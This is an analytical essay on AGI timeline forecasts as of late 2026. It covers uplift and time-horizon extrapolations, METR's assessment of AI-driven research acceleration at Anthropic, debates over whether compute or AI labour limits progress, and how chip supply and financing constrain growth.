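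Both inputs to this calculation, the required time horizon and its doubling time, are uncertain. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the median requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. A three-year requirement would move the calculated date to the end of 2029. In the same update, Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland chose 4.5. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At 210 days, the one-year horizon would not be reached until September 2031.

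The doublings may also get faster. AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the AI Futures Project expects the horizon to grow at an increasing rate and eventually become infinite. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, AI reaches a one-year horizon after 25 months, instead of 37 at a constant doubling time, and an infinite one after 40. Observers disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up, and a few years of data can't settle the question. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to AC.

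Benchmark tasks may also be easier for AI than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs inside two companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. AC would arrive that much later if it required a one-year horizon on real work and the gap stayed constant, but Naam found that the gap was widening. A forecaster could fairly reply that the one-year requirement already allows for the difference because it refers to benchmark tasks, but this makes the choice of one year even more of a guess.

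**Revenue.** So far, the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The group extends this relationship and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC. Revenue is easy to observe and shows that customers find the systems useful. However, it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, and both are weak evidence of coding ability. The revenue threshold for an AC is also very uncertain. The forecasters expect revenue to multiply by five to seven each year, and at sixfold growth a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by 1.3 years.

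**Coding uplift** is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The group gives the uplift method the most weight because the definition of AC is more closely tied to uplift than to revenue or time horizon. If a company would rather lose all its engineers than its AI, the AI must be speeding up their work many times over. The method's weakness is that estimates of present uplift rely heavily on what engineers say about their own productivity.

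### The uplift calculation

The simple version of the uplift method needs only three inputs. It extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help at all. If that quantity doubles at a steady rate,

months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the present uplift from AI was a factor of 2. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In Anthropic's internal survey that April, the average answer was 4. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, where one would expect AI to help less than in coding alone.

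Kokotajlo set the doubling time at five months. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it more, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth was slower.

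Kokotajlo's figure for uplift at AC was 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. Uplift goes from 2 to 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty, and it reaches 20 about a month later, in May 2028. Other inputs give quite different dates:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Months from August 2026 | Arrival of AC |
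|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 34 | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 20 | 53 | January 2031 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 | May 2027 |

The requirement affects the date least here. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months. Present uplift and its doubling time affect the date much more, and trusting METR's study would give a very different date from trusting Anthropic's staff.

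Unlike this calculation, the full model allows for changes in the growth of compute and human labour and for the effect of automation on research. It also makes uplift accelerate as AC approaches, because fewer coding tasks remain that AI can't do. In August, Kokotajlo's overall median for AC was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple result.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizon, revenue and uplift all gave nearly the same date, and this made him a little more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because one person chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but acknowledged that they might have subconsciously confirmed what they already believed.

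### The surprise of November 2026

In its report on Anthropic three months later, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the doubling in pace. Lifland and colleagues derived their 1.7-fold acceleration from that guess, because 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The August model had given that acceleration less than a 4 percent chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group.

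The error was larger than it may sound, because research depends on more than labour. To speed up overall progress 1.7 times, AI would have to make employees considerably more than 1.7 times as productive.

One result that had a 4 percent chance of happening doesn't refute a model. METR's estimate was also very uncertain. METR considered any overall acceleration between 1.3-fold and threefold plausible. If AI caused the same share of that acceleration, its contribution would be between about 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. If it was near 1.2-fold, the August model might have been roughly right.

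The forecasters kept the model's equations and input ranges but discarded every run that did not show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. The remaining runs produced the February 2027 date for SAR. In a typical one, AI's research judgement had already reached the level of a median human researcher by September 2026, and automation then sped up progress further. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May makes the date later, because an increase from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than most of the runs had shown.

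Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from new evidence if the model is basically sound and only its inputs were wrong, but it can't add a mechanism the model lacks. Very few of the original runs had accelerated that much, so the February date comes from unusual combinations of inputs that nobody had chosen for their plausibility.

The simpler extrapolations partly avoid this problem because they need fewer assumptions. Two of them gave two dates each. The date based on research judgement depends on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about its inputs. The method based on uplift per ECI point gives December 2027 if employees' reports of past uplift are accurate, and July if AI provided no meaningful help a year earlier. The July date is earlier because, in that case, the same acceleration took less time to develop. In Davidson's newer toy model, superintelligence arrives in about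 a year if software improvements alone can sustain a runaway, which implies SAR in 2027. But whether they can is one of the main questions in dispute.

These results make SAR in 2027 a serious possibility, although nearly all of them would shift to later dates if METR had overestimated AI's contribution. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR probably did overestimate it, because Anthropic may have expanded its experimental compute faster than usual.

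### How much the inputs matter

The uplift reports leave a wide range of defensible inputs. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI, and doubts that the researchers would agree. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI rather than the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40 percent of the team's staff or 30 percent of its compute, which by Tadepalli's estimate implies a speed-up of only about 1.3.

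If we start from October and keep Kokotajlo's other two inputs, AC is four months away with an uplift of 12 and two and a half years away with an uplift of 1.3. Neither uplift is quite the right input, because both concern research work as a whole and the OpenAI question also leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. The true figure probably lies between the two, but the gap is large enough to move AC's arrival from 2027 to 2029.

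An older exercise produced an even wider spread. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some inputs to Epoch's 2023 Direct Approach model with forecasts that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts had made in a 2022 tournament. The model resembles Cotra's but derives the compute requirement from how AI performance improves with scale. The milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI that raises world output at least 15 percent above its previous annual record.

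| | Epoch's inputs | Experts' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34 to 91% | 6 to 20% | 6 to 11% |
| Yearly growth in software efficiency | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |

The medians are 29 years apart, although all three columns use the same requirement. Growth in spending accounted for the largest part of the difference, and algorithmic progress for nearly as much. The 200 percent a year in Alexander's retrospective is a threefold annual increase, which is inside Epoch's range and well outside the other two. This comparison is rough because the tournament question was about efficiency in image recognition.

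The participants did not accept the model's conclusions even when it used their own inputs. For the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the model gave a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave 3.75 percent when asked directly. Some of that gap must come from the difference in milestones, since a system could have enough compute to transform the economy long before output jumped by 15 percent. The superforecasters may also have doubted that enough compute would produce such a system. Changing the model's inputs for spending or algorithms cannot represent that doubt, because the model assumes that a compute requirement exists and that meeting it is enough.

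The AI Futures Project's forecasters have the same problem on a smaller scale. In August they used the same equations and mostly the same evidence, but Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their 90th percentiles were much further apart, at 2030, 2050 and 2070. Changing the equations can matter as much as changing the inputs. When the group replaced its original model in December 2025, its median for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, mainly because the new model handled automated research differently, and less because of new evidence.

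Sarma and colleagues accept that compute trends have predictive value, but they object that influential models lack independent validation and that too few forecasts have reached their dates for anyone to check how reliable the methods are. They want outsiders to test the assumptions as rigorously as they would test a climate model. The AI Futures Project has made this easier than most by publishing its inputs and letting visitors to its website change them, which also made its error in August easy to see.

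The last part of the calculation, from SAR to TED-AI, has the least evidence behind it. When the AI Futures Project released the model, it called the conversion of research ability into general ability very rough. METR's report concerns research inside an AI company, so, as Tadepalli points out, it can't show whether AI researchers could quickly build systems that master other professions. Building such systems might require data that companies can collect only by putting AI to work in those fields.

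*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of the model to quantify this objection. It separates two kinds of research judgement: knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale, and knowing whether a better test score reflects real value. Companies can train AI on the first because the results come back quickly, but the second is hard to check. If both improve at the rate in the AI Futures Model, three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves at only half a standard deviation, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. Nobody has measured the second rate well enough to choose between the two dates.

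## Whether compute or AI labour sets the pace of research

The 2027 forecasts rest on the claim that AI already speeds up its own development. The two main inputs to AI research are labour and experimental compute. Labour is everything researchers do, such as thinking of ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Experimental compute is the computing power used to run the trials that show which ideas work. A company with a capable AI can multiply its research labour within months by running thousands of copies of it, but the copies still need chips to test their ideas.

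AGI could arrive soon, even if the supply of chips grows no faster than before, if extra labour alone makes research much faster. But if experiments are the constraint, automated researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips, and the date will depend on how fast companies can get more of them. The most detailed evidence comes from inside one company, and people who accept the main finding still disagree about whether compute or labour produced it.

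### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The data included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased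 models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it was unable to discuss, but outsiders can't check most of its reasons. The redacted evidence was also inconclusive, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

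The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the 1.9 a measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own models are probably the better guide to its pace.

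The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise a steady rate of progress. The unreleased models rule out that reading, but outsiders cannot test them.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (those with clear instructions and checkable answers). They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A year earlier, METR (2025) had asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration before 2029, which it defined as two years with as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

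METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. New training methods, for example, can raise the pace without any automation of research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

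Anthropic's own estimate was not far from METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

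The cause of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety policy as well as for forecasters. The policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires that progress be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI's automation of research, rather than extra compute or other inputs, plausibly explain the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

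### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra, whose brain-based forecast shaped the earlier models, works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) started from a doubled pace and worked backwards in three steps to infer how much help researchers must be getting.

Progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimated that they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

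Better algorithms in turn come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays on its old trend, labour has to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9, which is the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and new chips used to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding improvements. When research moves twice as fast, the difficulty rises faster, but the human workforce grows much as before, so AI's contribution must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guessed that after several months at that pace, the uplift from AI has to be about 10.

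An uplift of 10 in this sense is worth far more than giving every researcher ten colleagues, because a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She noted that this closely matched reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration and that experimental compute did not grow unusually fast. It then works out how large the uplift from AI must have been. If either assumption is wrong, the required uplift is smaller and no longer matches the staff reports.

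### Research-compute elasticity

How far it falls depends on the research-compute elasticity: the percentage by which algorithmic progress speeds up when a company has 1 percent more experimental compute. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a value in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, as part of a model that fits in two lines:

pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

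pace of overall progress = 2/3 × pace of algorithmic progress + 1/3

All quantities are relative to trend, so 1 means business as usual. Labour is the factor by which AI speeds up everything researchers do. The exponent 0.45 is the elasticity. In the second line, two-thirds of normal progress comes from algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, which faster researchers and extra experiments don't directly affect.

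Suppose a company has twice the experimental compute its trend would give it, and nothing else changes. Algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.366. The overall pace is 2/3 × 1.366 + 1/3, or 1.24 times normal. With ten times the compute, algorithmic progress is 2.82 times as fast as normal and overall progress 2.21 times.

Labour has slightly more effect. A tenfold uplift with no extra compute multiplies the overall pace by 2.7, and doubling the pace requires a 5.3-fold uplift. This is lower than Cotra's figure mainly because the formula describes the moment of the change, before ideas become harder to find.

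Greenblatt chose the constants by judgement, and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible values for the elasticity. The choice makes a large difference:

| Research-compute elasticity | Overall pace with twice the experimental compute | Overall pace with ten times the experimental compute | Labour uplift that doubles the overall pace without extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.66 | 3.7 |
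| 0.45 | 1.24 | 2.21 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.42 | 3.67 | 21 |

Companies' own estimates vary as widely. Anthropic wrote of Mythos Preview that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Its staff had reported an uplift of 4, so the company apparently assumed that a doubling requires about 40. Redwood Research found this very hard to believe and put the AI Futures Project's equivalent figure at about 8. An uplift of 10 alarms Cotra, but it would be little cause for alarm if a doubling requires 40.

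The formula also assumes that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. With enough labour, progress could become as fast as you like on a fixed stock of chips. That can't be true without limit, and Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. If labour and compute substitute for each other poorly, the result is quite different. As an illustration, keep the same weights but replace the product with a weighted harmonic mean:

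pace of algorithmic progress = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labour + 0.45 ÷ experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on trend, even unlimited labour now speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of only 2.2 and overall progress by a factor of 1.8. Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 would take a labour uplift of about 15, compared with 3.7 in Greenblatt's version. Chips would also become far more valuable once labour was plentiful. At a labour uplift of 10, doubling experimental compute would raise the overall speed-up from 1.65 to 2.7.

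Greenblatt thinks the original formula is closer to the truth, and METR's figures give that view some support. If AI labour caused most of the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace, experiments can't constrain research as tightly as the harmonic version implies. But this inference again requires knowing how much experimental compute Anthropic used. A company could measure the elasticity more directly by giving randomly chosen teams twice the usual compute for a few months and comparing their results with those of other teams.

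Compute and AI labour are both growing. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates that compute is tripling every year. At Greenblatt's elasticity of 0.45, that would multiply research input by about 1.6 each year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while AI uplift reached 3.5, research input would be 5.1 times as large. Some of that growth would only offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, as past growth has.

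### Whether Anthropic ran more experiments

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, then changed his mind. His main objection is that METR ruled out training compute as the explanation but not experimental compute. He thinks it extremely likely that Anthropic's experimental compute grew faster than its old trend, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Experimental compute at twice the trend level would explain the 1.24-fold acceleration calculated above without any contribution from AI labour.

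That would reduce the uplift needed to explain METR's result. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace requires an uplift of 5.3 if experimental compute is on trend, but 3 if it is twice the trend level.

Six days later, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, made the argument more precise. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of K makes each extra chip worth more than before until the company has K times as many chips. If chips cost the same however many the company uses, it should respond to a fourfold uplift by running four times as much experimental compute. Each input's share of the credit is then proportional to its exponent, which gives 55 percent to labour and 45 percent to compute. AI labour's share of METR's 80 percent is therefore 0.55 × 80, or 44 percent. Tadepalli says that AI's share is below half with other equations too.

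The assumption that a company can expand its compute so freely is weak. At Cotra's uplift of 10, a full response would require ten times the trend level of experimental compute. If the trend is a tripling every year, Anthropic would have had to multiply its experimental compute by thirty in a single year. It could take chips from customers or training runs, but if experiments already used half of its chips, for example, moving all the others across would only double the amount. A partial response seems more likely. With an uplift of 3 and twice the compute, labour would account for about two-thirds of the extra algorithmic progress, which is less than METR's 80 percent but more than Tadepalli's 44 percent.

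The "cause" of the acceleration is also ambiguous. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI triggered the whole acceleration, even though the chips contributed part of it. METR's 80 percent could be right in that sense. For forecasting, though, the chips' contribution matters, because an acceleration that needs ever more chips will slow when the company can't get enough. Tadepalli also concludes that limiting research compute would be a more effective form of regulation than METR's figure suggests.

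Cotra's post explicitly states the assumption that Tadepalli disputes, but it does not answer the objections, which Tadepalli published sixteen days later. Both sides use an equation from Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modelling. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so METR's estimate surprised Greenblatt, who was among the people best placed to predict it.

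METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, Lorica reports, although Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. The finding counts against the idea that experiments will soon halt progress, but it is compatible with Tadepalli's account if Anthropic can keep adding chips.

### How much faster the researchers work

The estimate of a twelvefold uplift came from informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji to say how much the latest model had sped up their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Researchers outside AI companies are no better at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, open-source programmers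 thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

Tadepalli suspects that answering in multiples inflates the answers, since people who say they are "12x" as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100 percent more productive. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours with AI and would probably have needed a full working week without it, a fivefold speed-up. But that was an unusual burst of writing, and most of his work does not go five times as fast.

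Tadepalli claims that a sevenfold uplift would make up for losing 98 percent of Anthropic's researchers, or 91 percent of its experimental compute. Adding people helps less than making the same people faster, and his figures follow from Greenblatt's formula if a team's effective speed grows with the square root of its size. A company left with 2 percent of its researchers would then work at about a seventh of its normal speed, which a sevenfold uplift would cancel. For compute, a sevenfold uplift multiplies algorithmic progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9, and cutting compute to 9 percent of its former level divides progress by the same amount.

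With an uplift of 12, the formula implies that Anthropic should prefer to lose more than 99 percent of its researchers. Few people at the company would probably agree, although the question is a strange one. A firm with so few people left would also lose knowledge and judgement that this kind of formula leaves out.

The trade-offs that OpenAI's researchers chose, reported in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026), were smaller and more realistic. Under the same rules, the median answer of 40 percent of staff corresponds to an uplift of √(1 ÷ 0.6), or 1.29, and the alternative of 30 percent of compute corresponds to (1 ÷ 0.7)^(0.45 ÷ 0.55), or 1.34. The two uplifts are close, which suggests that OpenAI's researchers value compute and colleagues in roughly the proportions that Greenblatt guessed.

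An uplift of 1.3 would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent, but that figure excludes the help that GPT-5.2 already gave. If GPT-5.2 gave an uplift of 1.5 over no AI, the total uplift would be about 1.95 and overall progress would be about 30 percent faster. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than the survey implies.

Kwa based his estimate on the amount of code produced rather than on people's opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a simple model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. The result hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, AI must have made coding far faster to produce so much code, which frees a lot of time for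 other work. If it substitutes well, researchers must have shifted time towards coding, so some of the extra code came from longer hours of coding and the productivity gain per hour was smaller. These two effects nearly cancel over a wide range of assumptions.

The amount of useful code is more doubtful, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. From a small METR trial, Kwa roughly estimates that it writes 1.83 times as many, which would cut the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2. Researchers also produce tools and charts they would never have bothered to write by hand, and these may add little to research. After weighing such problems, Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 for the uplift, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

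The table puts these estimates through Greenblatt's formula, with experimental compute on trend and no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Source of the estimate | Labour uplift | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trade-off survey, compared with GPT-5.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview, in Redwood Research's post | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate, mid-2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
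| Anthropic's staff survey, spring 2026 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Cotra's inference from METR's report | About 10 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | Up to 12 | 2.9 |

Some of the spread is real because the estimates cover different months and, in OpenAI's case, a different company. Anthropic's code output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, and its uplift may well have grown again by October. The figures in the last column also fall if ideas get harder to find. In Tadepalli's first analysis, for example, a sevenfold uplift gave an acceleration of about 1.6, whereas the formula alone gives 2.3.

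An uplift of 3 or 4, together with a moderate increase in experimental compute, would fit METR's estimate without requiring anyone to work ten times as fast. On that reading, AI labour and compute both play a substantial role, and AI has still more than doubled the speed of some of the world's most skilled researchers.

### What other companies' results add

OpenAI also measured how often its agents finish research tasks without help. Among tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent in October, up from 23 percent in March. Performance depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but failed 75 percent of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models.

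If these tasks represented all research work, and agents did 46 percent of it instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, research labour would go about 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). Partial help with the other tasks would raise that figure, and time spent checking the agents' work would lower it. The tasks may not be representative, though, because researchers presumably hand over the ones they expect agents to manage.

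Two months earlier OpenAI had announced that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. In the October results, unaided agents failed at more than half of tasks lasting only a few hours, which shows how much that description depends on human direction. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity, such as code written and experiments run.

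The activity figures contain a hint of a compute limit. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a forum comment on OpenAI's charts, reports that researchers' use of AI had grown about 900 percent since July and code per contributor had risen roughly eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. One would expect this if researchers lacked the chips to test all their new ideas and code. But they may also have run larger experiments, or used AI to choose them better, and the number of experiments alone cannot distinguish these cases.

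Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's results should lower confidence in METR's. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI labour had nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a large effect too. Tadepalli makes a similar point about Google DeepMind, which many people had dismissed. Its newest Gemini models did very well on benchmarks, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's results for Anthropic. If automated research were now the main source of progress, a company with weaker internal models should have found it hard to catch up. Tadepalli admits that Anthropic and OpenAI may still have a large lead in unreleased models. Other differences between the companies, including Google's access to its own chips, also weaken the comparison.

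### Progress beyond checkable tasks

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks because the index measures those. Lorica cautions that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. This matters for recursive self-improvement because choosing research directions and interpreting ambiguous results are among the hardest parts of research to specify.

Self-improvement may also be slower than the index suggests. Models speed up research through their performance on real work, which may be rising more slowly than their benchmark scores, as Naam's comparison in the previous section suggested. If so, each new model adds less to the next one's development than its score implies. Self-improvement is still possible, because performance on real work is rising too. OpenAI's agents, for example, doubled their success rate on delegated research tasks between March and October. METR relied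 mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that evidence may have included better measures of real research than the public index.

Tadepalli's remaining objection is that METR's report has no bearing on the step from automated AI research to expertise in other fields. He finds it plausible that work without clear measures of success will hold AI back, but admits he has not studied the question enough to take a firm position. The AI Futures Project treats the step to other fields as one more research problem, which faster research would solve sooner. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year also depends on the acceleration compounding, with each gain in capability speeding up the search for the next. Whether the acceleration can compound for long without a matching increase in chips depends on the elasticity, which nobody outside the companies has measured.

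## How money, chips and electricity limit the growth of compute

The supply of chips is easier to measure than the elasticity, because listed companies publish what they spend and satellite images show what they build. The compute used in frontier training runs has been growing much faster than the output of AI chips, and this difference in growth rates can't last long.

### Current growth rates

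The first four rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, and the next two from its *Data Insights*. The last comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which added up the companies' quarterly results.

| Quantity | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| Compute in the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
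| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, to the third quarter of 2026 | 1.84-fold |

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. If a company spends 3.5 times as much and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute, it gets 5.2 times the compute. The growth rate of training compute is the least certain of these figures, because developers have published little about their largest models since early 2025.

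Longer training runs are one way for training compute to grow faster than chip production for a while. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, but that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, they will reach that length around 2027. If runs then stop lengthening, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold, unless companies add chips faster.

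The other way for the leading developers to get more compute is to take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers had less than half. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. If the two companies' combined share starts at 20 percent and grows by a third each year, it reaches 40 percent in two and a half years and 80 percent in five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world total.

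### What a training cluster costs and who pays

A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much power as a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit of computing capacity.

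A single training run costs much less than the cluster it runs on. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from a careers nonprofit, estimates that a 2028 run with about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute would cost $6 billion, on a cluster worth $60 billion. The owner can use the same chips to run experiments and serve customers before and after the run. A developer therefore needs someone to finance the whole cluster, which will earn money over several years.

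*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how Anthropic financed its recent expansion. Investors led by funds that Apollo manages committed $34.5 billion in loans to a company created to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and must cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of this guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest. The other $4.5 billion pays 8.5 percent, partly because it has no guarantee and partly because its investors are last in line for repayment.

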